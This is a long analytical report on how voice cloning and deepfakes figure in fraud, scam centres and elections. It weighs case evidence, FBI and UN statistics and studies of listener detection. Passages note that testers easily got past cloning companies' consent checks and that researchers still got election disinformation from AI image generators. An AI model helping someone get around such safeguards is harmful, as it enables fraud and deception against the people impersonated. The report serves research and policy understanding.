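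Neural networks replaced the cutting and joining of sounds by hand. At first, developers trained a separate model for each speaker. The model predicted how that person would say a written sentence, and training reduced the difference between the prediction and a real recording. Users still needed transcribed recordings, a suitable computer and enough experience to recognise a badly trained model. The 2017 face swap required similar work.

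A general model removes most of that work. The developer trains it on a great many speakers, so that it learns how speech varies from one person to another. In simplified form, it then works like this:

speech = *G*(text, *E*(sample))

*E* turns a short recording of the target into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and *G* generates speech from written text in a voice that matches those numbers. The user does not need to train anything. *When voices can be cloned*, a paper about singers, gives the example of NaturalSpeech 2, which was trained on 44,000 hours of audio, or about five years of continuous sound.

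Cloning a voice now takes only a short recording. In 2019, one company let anyone clone a voice by uploading at least a minute of speech, according to the Daily Herald's *An AI first*. A year later, Bateman noted that a leading seller got passable results from one minute and that other programs could make a very crude copy from three seconds. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people from recordings of each person answering two prompts. They used a commercial product that costs as little as $5 a month. The beginners whom Mehta and colleagues tested had got only a vague likeness from a program released several years earlier.

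Holding a conversation in someone else's voice is harder than producing a single sentence. If the software reads out typed text, the criminal has to type fast enough to avoid suspicious pauses or prepare the lines in advance. With voice conversion, the criminal speaks and the software changes the sound of the voice but keeps the words. The speaker still has to supply much of the timing and manner. *When voices can be cloned* makes a similar point about singers, since copying their vocal tone doesn't necessarily reproduce their phrasing and timing. A criminal using voice conversion therefore needs less technical skill than one who trained a model in the past, but still has to be a reasonably good actor.

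### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues played their clones to 604 people in two experiments. In one, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices might be AI-made. The median listener answered "same" for every pair of real recordings of one speaker, and for 83% of pairs that combined a real recording with a clone of that speaker. For pairs of different real speakers whom software had matched for similar voices, the median was 11%, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

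The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-made. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If 100 out of 10,000 calls used a clone, someone who judged every call at these rates would catch 61 clones and miss 39. They would also wrongly suspect more than 3,200 genuine callers, and few people would keep trusting their ear after that many false alarms.

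Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which listeners were right more often, 70% to 80% of the time, but none of them used the best commercial software. The lower accuracy in 2025 may mean that clones have improved, though the studies also used different speakers and clip lengths.

*VIPBench* (2026), a collection of 124,876 judgements by 1,290 listeners, found clones less convincing than the 2025 experiment did. When listeners compared a clone with a real recording of the same speaker, they took the two for the same person in 59% of responses, compared with about 80% in 2025. The gap could come from differences in the software or the clips. Listeners may also have already known some of the voices, which belonged to 100 public figures, whereas Barrington and colleagues used ordinary people whom their listeners were unlikely to know. If familiarity explains the gap, the lower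 figure is the better guide to fraud, because the victim usually knows the person whose voice the criminal has copied.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* likewise reports that, under certain conditions, listeners could not tell cheaply made clones from real recordings. Brief training may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, it changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

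None of these experiments reproduces a fraudulent call, because the listeners had nothing at stake and no reason to hurry. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security firm Symantec, said in the Daily Herald article that some faked voices of 2019 would not fool anyone in a "calm, collected environment". Thieves explained odd noises and delays by blaming a lift, a car or a rush to the airport. A frightened or hurried victim is probably easier to fool than a paid volunteer. But a victim can also ask questions, which a volunteer listening to a five-second clip can't do. The experiments measure how closely a clone resembles the person, and that alone doesn't determine whether a fraud succeeds.

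### A box to tick

A company that sells voice cloning could check that the speaker has agreed to it. In early 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested the checks in six products by trying to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings. Its report *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew (2025), those four only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to copy the voice.

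The other two asked for more. One required a live recording, which the testers easily got round. The other required the speaker to read out a statement of consent, which NBC Miami described as somewhat effective because it is hard to fake without a clone from another service. That exception weakens the protection considerably, since the other service may only require the user to tick a box, and the stricter company can do little about clones made elsewhere.

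Consumer Reports tested each company's rules at one point in time, and the companies may have changed them since. It also did not test what happens after a clone is made, such as whether a company can trace a fraudulent recording to the account that produced it. Still, ticking a box to get access to a cloning tool takes no skill.

### The energy company's Friday call

Late one Friday afternoon in March 2019, the managing director of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the head of its German parent company. The caller addressed him by name and told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within an hour to avoid late-payment fines. The bank details came by email. The director found the request "rather strange" but sent €220,000, about $243,000.

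The criminals then rang to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and rang a third time that day to ask for another payment. The director had accepted the voice, but by then he had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the latest call came from an Austrian number, which exposed the fraud. He rang his real boss, and while they were speaking the impostor called again.

If the criminals did use AI, it supplied only the sound of one man's voice. They had to find out for themselves who ran the parent company, who reported to him in Britain, and that this person could send a large sum on his own authority. They needed his phone number, a recording of his boss (unless they used a human mimic) and a story about a supplier that he would accept. They also needed an account in Hungary to receive the payment, and others in Mexico and elsewhere to move it on before anyone froze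 it. The Friday deadline helped too, because it left little time for checks.

The evidence that the criminals used AI is thin. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, said that nobody had recorded the call and that it did not know what software the criminals had used. The police inquiry ended without identifying a suspect. The only support is the director's memory of his boss's accent and intonation, and the opinion of Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, who believed the criminals had used commercial software. Kirsch had copied his own voice with one such product and thought the result sounded real, but his test showed only that the criminals could have used a voice clone.

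Bateman wrote only that the criminals "apparently" used voice cloning. The obvious alternative is a good mimic, who could hide mistakes behind a false sense of urgency, as Bateman noted. A mimic would also have found it easier to answer whatever the director said, since the software Bateman described ran from a keyboard. However, the director had spoken to his boss several times and recognised the melody of his voice. The Wall Street Journal reported that several officials called this the first cybercrime they knew of in which criminals "clearly drew on AI", but "possibly" would have been a better word than "clearly".

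### Arup's fifteen transfers

The theft from Arup, a British engineering company, was about a hundred times larger. In January 2024 a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting the employee to a group video conference about confidential transactions. According to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to legislators in June 2024, the impostor gave instructions during the meeting, ended it on a pretext and continued by instant message. The employee authorised payments to five local bank accounts. The Standard reported 15 transfers within a week. They totalled HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

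Police said that everyone in the conference except the victim was fake, but that the criminals had made the videos beforehand and there was no dialogue with the victim (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). This differs from the common picture of a live meeting full of face-swapped executives. Tech Monitor quotes the officer Baron Chan as saying he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos and "used artificial intelligence to add fake voices". On that account, the footage may have been largely genuine, and AI mainly supplied the voices.

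A recording can't answer questions, so the criminals relied on rank to keep the employee from asking any. A junior employee seldom interrupts a chief financial officer, police inspector Tyler Chan told The Standard, and fraudsters in such meetings give their orders and leave at once, saying they are busy. The Arup criminals also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable. The Standard does not say whether the one-to-one calls were live, and they are hard to reconcile with the statement that there was no interaction.

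The criminals also had to pick an employee who could authorise payments of this size and know which senior colleagues that person would expect to see. They needed a reason for secrecy that would stop the employee from checking with anyone, and it worked for a week, although the employee had been suspicious at first. They also needed five bank accounts in Hong Kong that could receive HK$200 million. Fortune (2024) reported Arup's statement that none of its internal systems had been compromised, so the criminals seem not to have hacked the company. The public record does not show whether they learned about its staff from websites, earlier phishing or an insider.

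In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". Social engineering means manipulating people instead of breaking into computers. The description fits, because the fake conference was part of a longer confidence trick that people would have recognised decades earlier.

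The use of AI is better established in the Arup case than in the 2019 case. Arup confirmed to Fortune that "fake voices and images were used", and the police investigated while the messages and bank records were fresh. But according to the official account, the police only "believed" that the criminals had made the conference from public clips. They had arrested nobody when they first announced the case and were still investigating in June 2024. Without a suspect's computer, they could say little about which tools the criminals had used or how much skill those tools required.

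Pre-recorded video worked at least once more in Hong Kong. In May 2024, an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police again believed that the criminals had altered public videos and played them during the meeting.

Hong Kong police recorded three deepfake frauds in 2024, compared with 9,204 cases of telephone deception, according to the government's *LCQ11* of February 2025. These figures probably understate how common deepfake fraud was, because a victim who hears a cloned voice on the phone may report an ordinary phone scam. When a legislator asked how many blackmail cases since 2025 had involved AI, the government replied in July 2026 that the police keep no such figure, because they treat AI as a tool and not as a type of crime.

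### What the FBI counted

The United States has the largest published count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public, and its report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to PPC Land, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints mentioned AI, or 2.2%. The people who made them reported losing $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

The table compares these losses with all losses in the same categories, which come from a brochure by the FBI's IC3.

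| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | $19 million | $1.3 billion | 1.4% |
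| Employment | about $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |
| **All types, including others** | **$893 million** | **$20.9 billion** | **4.3%** |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the $893 million, and the AI in those frauds can be a fake video of a celebrity, a chatbot that writes the messages or an invented profile picture. The total therefore doesn't measure voice cloning. The two frauds described above belong under business email compromise, the FBI's category for payment fraud. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 1% of that category's losses. Losses in the category have grown from $1.7 billion in 2019 to $3 billion, but the recorded AI cases are responsible for hardly any of the increase.

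In the voice-cloning crime that families hear most about, a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. The FBI calls these distress scams and recorded a little over $5 million in losses from those involving AI, about 0.6% of its total for AI-related losses. The low figure is consistent with Bateman's doubt that scams using relatives' cloned voices would become common, but it measures losses, not calls, and many families may never report a call.

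SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives a far larger figure, attributing $7.748 billion in losses to distress and tech-support scams against older Americans. According to PPC Land, that sum is what people aged 60 and over lost to all the crime in the report, most of which had no recorded connection with AI.

The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud again accounts for most of the difference. The average loss was about $145,000 in the 4,356 investment complaints that mentioned AI and $14,500 in the other 18,000 or so that mentioned it. The higher overall average therefore doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can take from a victim.

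### Errors in both directions

IC3's staff label a complaint as AI-related only if the person who filed it mentions AI. Someone who didn't suspect that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI, and the listening experiments suggest that many people wouldn't suspect it. The FBI accepts that it misses cases for this reason, and SecureWorld describes the $893 million as a minimum.

The $632 million isn't quite a minimum, because victims can also wrongly believe that AI was used. A grandparent who has heard about voice cloning may later decide that the sobbing stranger on the phone was using a cloned voice. Bateman mentioned such reports in 2020 and noted that nobody had verified them. A complaint could also mention AI because the criminals were selling shares in a bogus AI company or a supposedly AI-run trading program. If the FBI's staff label those complaints as AI-related too, part of the total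 reflects what the criminals claimed to sell rather than the tools they used.

The gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion total for investment fraud is weak evidence of an undercount, because it would look the same if most of those frauds had used no AI. The FBI's report nevertheless takes it to show that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. To find out how many cases the label misses, investigators would have to examine a random sample of complaints, including the recordings and messages, and look for AI whether or not the victim had mentioned it.

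Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not show how much AI added. If a gang takes $100,000 with the help of a chatbot and would have taken $90,000 without it, the whole $100,000 goes into the total. There is also no earlier year to compare with. The count of cases is probably too low overall, because so few people can recognise a good clone. It is much less clear whether the total overstates or understates the harm that AI caused.

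### Faces for hire

Much investment fraud comes from organised centres in Southeast Asia, some of which use trafficked people as forced labour. The workers often befriend a target online for weeks before suggesting an investment, a method known as pig butchering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in July 2026 that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, Poppy McPherson reported for Reuters. That is about a hundred times the losses in the FBI's AI complaints, but the two figures cover different countries and the UN estimate includes scams of every kind.

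A victim who has been messaging an attractive stranger eventually wants a video call. The same UN report, as quoted by Biometric Update, lists "real-time deepfake video and voice during live calls" among the things generative AI now lets criminals do. Organised groups, at least, are therefore now using the live face swaps that Bateman thought possible in 2020.

The centres still hire people to appear on camera. Someone has to speak the victim's language, remember earlier conversations and be charming. A Wired investigation, summarised by Chloe Aiello in Inc., found dozens of Telegram channels recruiting "AI face models", many of them young women. Software usually replaces the model's face during the call, which lets the model match the photographs the victim has already seen, and presumably one model can play several characters.

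Other hired people seem to use their own faces. The blog Frank on Fraud, which follows these job advertisements, describes one case in *The AI Model That Scammed My Mom Wants A New Job*. While looking through a recruitment channel, the blog's writer recognised a woman who had appeared in an attempted scam on his mother two months earlier. He could hardly have recognised her if software had replaced her face throughout. An "AI model" in these advertisements may therefore be a person who works with AI or one who doesn't, so the number of advertisements does not show how many live deepfakes there are.

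Criminals also still pay for entirely real people. An advertisement in Frank on Fraud's *Beautiful Scammers For Hire. Will Travel Too* offers "Pure European real-life models" for video calls, identity checks and meetings in person. According to the blog, models have asked for as much as $6,000 a month, with or without AI. If a face swap and a cloned voice could do the whole job, scam bosses who can use forced labour would have little reason to pay that. Advertisements show only what sellers offer, so they can't establish how the market divides between swapped faces and real ones. They do show that sellers still expect customers for human performers.

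### New criminals or busier ones

The UN report says that generative AI has reduced both the technical barriers to sophisticated fraud and the workforce it requires. Lower barriers should let in people who could not have committed the fraud before. Needing fewer workers mainly helps existing organisations, because the same staff can deal with more victims in more languages.

Most of the evidence fits the second effect. The centres were already large before live deepfakes, and criminals were already used to buying whatever they could not do themselves. The centres' business depends on things that AI does not supply, such as laundering, stolen data and workers who can't leave. Delphine Schantz, the UN office's regional representative, compared their operating model to "corporate franchising", with specialised departments for each of these. A year earlier, the office had reported that the syndicates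 were adopting service-based business models and AI-generated material, according to JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025).

That system could also help beginners, since they can rent the same services. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes an advertisement for people who want to run such scams alone, which includes the line "All you need are two phones and a computer." This is the best sign of new entrants in the material on scam centres. However, the seller is offering a monthly subscription for access to real women who will appear on video calls, so the barrier falls for solo scammers because someone else does the acting, with or without AI.

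In August 2023, Hong Kong police arrested nine members of a suspected syndicate that had stolen identities and used a face-swapping program to apply for loans online. Over about ten months the applications involved HK$200,000, or roughly HK$22,000 for each person arrested. The program may have got them past the lenders' identity checks, but the sums were small. The Arup criminals took a thousand times as much using videos that could not respond to questions.

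Neither case shows whether AI led anyone to commit crimes they otherwise wouldn't have. To find out, researchers would need to know what people convicted of AI-assisted fraud had done before, and whether they had tried and failed at older methods. The police never identified a suspect in the 2019 case, and in its account of the nine arrests in Hong Kong, the government did not say whether any of those arrested had a criminal record.

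## Elections and political deception

Unlike a fraudster, someone who wants to change an election with a deepfake has to reach thousands of voters before anyone exposes it, and enough of them must then switch sides or stay home. The best-known early warnings were that this would happen. By the end of 2026, researchers had not shown that a deepfake had changed any election, though two voice recordings, one from Slovakia and one from New Hampshire, are serious candidates.

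### The elections of 2018 and 2020

The American midterms of November 2018 came less than a year after the first deepfakes appeared on Reddit. Grossman, in *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election*, found "no credible evidence" that deepfakes had affected the elections. The video that caused a row that month was a cheap fake. The White House press secretary tweeted footage of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta in which his arm movements had apparently been sped up to make him look aggressive towards an intern. The White House then used the clip to justify suspending his press credentials.

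Grossman still thought it "only a matter of time" before deepfakes influenced an election, and similar warnings came before the 2020 presidential election. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, later wrote that those concerns "were not borne out". They said so in passing and gave no count, so the evidence for 2020 is thinner than for 2024.

### Counting the fakes of 2024

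Kapoor and Narayanan made that remark in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). The title uses "deepfakes" loosely, since the 78 entries include chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. The entries came from WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to create political content in that year's elections worldwide.

The two researchers judged that nobody had meant to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

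Other groups counted different things. Much of the work came from CETaS, the security research centre of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation* and TechInformed reported its results. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* gives a figure from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body.

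| Who counted | Elections covered | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Worldwide, 2024 | Known political uses of AI | 78, of which 35 were political deception |
| CETaS, in TechInformed | 112 national elections from January 2023 to spring 2024 | Elections with AI interference | 19 |
| CETaS, in Biometric Update | UK, 2024 | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 |
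| CETaS, in Biometric Update | France and the EU, 2024 | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 |
| International Panel, in CIVICUS | 50 countries, 2024 | Deepfakes used as electoral disinformation | 215 |

These totals can't meaningfully be added together or ranked, because one election can contain many fakes and a count of viral items leaves out the ones that few people saw. But all the totals are small. Even the largest averages about four fakes per country.

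All of these counts probably miss some cases. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that WIRED's database may have many gaps, and CETaS relied on published reports when it followed the British election. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) describes a call from CETaS for social media companies to give researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns. But a fake that reached a large share of a country's voters would be hard to hide from every journalist, so the counts are more likely to have missed fakes that went to a few people by phone or private message.

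Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told a British parliamentary committee that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any election result in 2024. He gave two main reasons. Misleading AI content was scarce compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

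### The Slovak recording

In September 2023, shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a pro-NATO party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Raza notes that it came out during the pre-election media silence, when the victim of a fake has the least chance to answer it. According to *Deepfakes Vs Democracy*, Meta's policy on manipulated media then prohibited fake videos but not fake audio. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer, which had campaigned to stop military aid to Ukraine.

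It is unclear who made the recording, with what tool or at what cost, so the case is poor evidence about how much skill it took. Its effect is also uncertain. Smer won by about five percentage points, 23% to 18%. To produce that lead by itself, the recording would have had to drive about one voter in 20 away from Šimečka's party. One in 40 would have been enough if they had all switched to Smer, but supporters of a pro-NATO party were unlikely to do that. Šimečka may have lost some votes because of the recording, but the election result isn't enough to determine how many.

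### The New Hampshire robocall

More is known about how the second recording was made. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

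The fake Biden call is about the clearest evidence of easy access that a single case can provide, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Biden won the primary, and nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that it could work only on someone who believed the president was calling personally to ask them not to vote.

They also argue that a voice impersonator could have done the job about as easily, since the call played a fixed recording. An impersonator might refuse or talk about it afterwards, and in principle a voice clone removes the need for an accomplice. But the consultant paid someone else to run the software, and that person then described the work in public. AI probably saved him some money and the trouble of finding a good mimic. He still needed a way to place the calls and a list of people to call, both of which political consultants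 had long before voice cloning.

### Why better tools may add little

Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar to each of the 39 deceptive items without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. None of their estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. Donald Trump shared AI images of Taylor Swift fans in T-shirts supporting him, but his campaign could have got much the same pictures by giving out shirts at a rally. In India, somebody made the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting the word "not" out of a real speech.

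Cheap fakes also outnumbered deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan cite counts in which cheap fakes were seven times as common in the 2024 American election, roughly ten times as common in the files of one Indian fact-checker, and more than 20 times as common in Bangladesh. These ratios compare items, not viewers, and they would omit any deepfake good enough to escape the fact-checkers. In *AI-generated deepfakes are not the problem*, Ingram describes an AI-generated news anchor in Bangladesh who accused American diplomats of interfering in the election. The commercial product used to make it cost as little as $24 a month, so cost can hardly explain why most deceivers there used older methods.

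The cost estimates apply best to campaigns and governments, which can easily afford a few hundred dollars. A teenager or a lone activist might not have the money or know whom to hire. The estimates are also for single items, and AI would save much more for someone who wanted a different fake for every district.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that a crude fake is enough for people who already agree with its message, because people look for information that fits what they think and are less sceptical of it when they find it. People on the other side will reject the claim however good the video is. Extra fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same partisans, who already have plenty to read and share. The security researcher Bruce Schneier agrees, and adds in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that people share political material as "a form of social signaling". Someone who shares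 a clip to show which side they are on has little reason to care how realistic it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis fits what CETaS found about audiences, but it covers persuasion better than turnout. The New Hampshire call imitated Biden's voice to discourage people who were likely to trust him from voting, without trying to change their opinions. Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where voters already get all the misinformation they want. Stockwell sees more danger in local elections, where voters may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

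In an earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan called distribution the main bottleneck, because AI makes content cheaper to produce but not cheaper to put in front of people. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes a recent Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. The stories were text, not deepfakes, but the operation complicates the bottleneck argument because AI helped the operatives reach those outlets' readers and benefit from their reputations.

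The misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had also argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI were overblown. *Generative Propaganda* agrees that deceptive deepfakes were rarer than expected but disputes the reasons. It says that Simon and his colleagues, like Kapoor and Narayanan, attribute the shortage to limits on quality, cost and distribution. It argues instead that influencers and political consultants feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations, so they made their use of AI obvious or used it to promote their own side. This description is a little unfair to the demand argument, which is about audiences, not technology. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If demand is the limit, deepfakes should stay marginal even if they become more acceptable. If reputation is the limit, their use should grow quickly once campaigns no longer expect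 to be punished for it.

### The midterms of November 2026

Campaign spending on AI-made ads did grow quickly. The Wesleyan Media Project, an American university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of it in the 2024 campaigns. Its first count for the 2026 midterms found at least $19.7 million by late May (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 11 October, the total had reached $137 million for 220 ads (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The total reported after the election was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

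The $187 million includes any ad made partly with AI, even if the software only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so it does not measure deception. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says that its researchers found the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, and that they missed some. The researchers described the count as "a new line of analysis" in May 2026, so they may have searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. Even so, search errors are unlikely to account for most of a 3,000-fold increase.

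Some of the ads were certainly deepfakes. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target:

- The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a realistic video of him reciting social media posts that he had written years earlier. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) called the "AI-generated" label easy to miss. Talarico had written the posts but never filmed the performance.
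- His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a fake Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue about God and gender.
- A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking him, and PolitiFact described the Talarico in them as lifelike.

The sponsors were a national party committee, a Senate campaign and an advocacy group. All of them could have paid for actors and editors before, so their ads are weak evidence of what unskilled people can do. Comparing the parties is more informative. Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81% of the AI-made ads counted by 11 October and 88% of the spending. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats, with few exceptions, were not using AI in ads. Both parties could buy the same software, so access can't explain the difference. Travis Ridout, a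 director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI ads. That supports the explanation in *Generative Propaganda* that concern about reputation had held campaigns back.

It is harder to say what the ads achieved. Talarico won, and the headline of Javaid (2026) on the election as a whole was *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But Democrats did better than the polls had predicted across the country, so a candidate could have lost votes to a deepfake and still won. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his primary in May after a political action committee ran a deepfake ad against him, and The Washington Times (2026) wrote that the ad "in part, did its job". But that race also had more advertising money than any other House race in history. These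 two results can't separate the effect of a deepfake from the effect of everything else that voters saw.

The rumours of fraud around election day are better evidence of what deceivers need. *After the Vote*, a report by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, found that thousands of accounts claimed that power cuts and machine errors at polling places were deliberate. The same accounts later posted misleading interpretations of the vote counts. These claims drew on real events, and making them did not require a video generator. They faded when President Trump said he was willing to accept the results, which suggests that his word mattered more than the quality of the evidence. But Open Measures did not report what share of the posts used AI, so deepfakes may have played some part.

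### Whether the warnings prevented the harm

Forecasters can argue that their warnings worked. By 2026 at least 29 American states had laws that prohibited or restricted AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire call $6 million for a recording that cost a dollar. A fine that large would discourage most people who work in politics and can be traced. PolitiFact observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

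The reply is less convincing for fakes in general. Leading technology companies promised to stop people using their products for deceptive election content, but *Deepfakes Vs Democracy* cites researchers who still got convincing election disinformation from AI image generators in 41% of attempts. Campaigns spent $187 million on AI ads in 2026 despite the state laws, though some of those ads were legal and the laws may have made others milder. Comparing similar races in states with and without such laws would test the reply better than the national totals do.

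Warnings may also have made voters harder to fool. Keir Giles made a similar argument about public awareness in 2020. In a March 2026 survey cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. But CETaS found that news reports which correctly identified deepfakes also seemed to spread them further, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

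### Effects too small to detect

The standard behind "no documented case of a changed result" is hard to meet. Suppose 200,000 people vote and the winner leads by 1,000 votes, or half a percentage point. A fake that persuaded 1,001 of the loser's supporters to stay at home would have decided the race. A survey of 2,000 voters has a margin of error of about two points either way, so it could not detect a shift that small, let alone trace it to one recording. Researchers would have the same trouble measuring the effect of most leaflets and speeches.

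The lack of documented cases is therefore strong evidence against the prediction that a wave of fakes would overwhelm an election, since many people would have noticed. It provides very little evidence about whether a deepfake has changed the result of a close local race.

The record of 2024 may also be out of date, because video generators have improved greatly since then. In the 2025 elections, CETaS found attempts to reduce turnout and more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. The midterms were the first large American test of the newer tools. Nobody has shown that the tools changed a result there, which is consistent with the demand argument, but small effects would have been hard to detect in a year of large swings towards one party.

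Wars and other emergencies may suit deceivers better than elections, because events move fast and reporters often can't reach the scene to check a clip. Counts of election fakes leave out these crises. Sam Stockwell of CETaS called the AI threat in such crises "poorly understood" in Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026). The weak effect of deepfakes on elections is therefore not a reliable guide to their effect in the wars of 2025 and 2026.

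### Real footage and real people taken for fakes

Deepfakes can do political harm without deceiving anyone. During the 2024 British election, people made sexual deepfakes of female politicians, several of whom said they felt distressed or sick. Stockwell warned that more cases could discourage women from standing for office. A study of changed votes would not measure this effect on who becomes a candidate.

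A count of fakes also leaves out genuine recordings that people wrongly dismiss as fake. In May 2024 a video of the British MP Rachael Maskell calling for mass migration to continue looked like a deepfake, because her lips and words did not seem to match. Verdict reports that the footage was real but from 2015, and that people were presenting it as new. That made it a cheap fake, so anyone who rejected it as AI-made was right that it was misleading but wrong about how.

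A Reform UK candidate had a worse experience that summer. His profile picture looked AI-edited, and a rumour spread that he did not exist. He was real, and he received online abuse. Stockwell partly blames exaggerated talk about AI for making it easier for such theories to spread, so the warnings may have contributed to a harm that Chesney and Citron had warned about.

No one knows how often voters disbelieve real footage. Experts interviewed for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) fear that this will happen, and Ridout worries that voters will decide to believe nothing. Voters who ask a chatbot whether footage is real may not get much help. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even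 when the chatbots had made the material themselves.

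## What still limits misuse: shared know-how and restrictions on tools

Political deceivers may gain little from better tools, but people who want sexual deepfakes gain a lot, so weak demand can't be limiting this kind of abuse. Many of these people still rely on teachers and hired makers, which they wouldn't need if AI had removed the need for skill. Restrictions on tools may be part of the reason, since someone refused by an ordinary chatbot has to find a harder method.

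### Learning from other users

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) draws on 282,154 comments from 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, all from June to November 2025. The 4chan comments came from one long-running discussion of sexual deepfakes, which users restart whenever it reaches the site's length limit. The researchers labelled 400 comments by hand according to what the poster was doing, such as sharing an image, asking for one or teaching, then trained a program to label the rest.

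Only 1.3% of the comments taught anything, even counting those that handed over a file or a link as well as those that explained how to use it. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers had to follow individuals over time. Because more than 95% of the comments were anonymous, they could follow only the 391 people who had posted under a name.

Of these, 172 had posted AI-made images or videos. The researchers counted a transition when someone first appeared in another role, usually as a participant in general conversation, and later posted AI-made content. Of the 71 people who made this transition, 40 (56.3%) had exchanged comments with a teacher beforehand. For example, one user asked for a guide to preparing training pictures. Another user, who had saved a copy, posted a link, and the first user later shared an image of their own.

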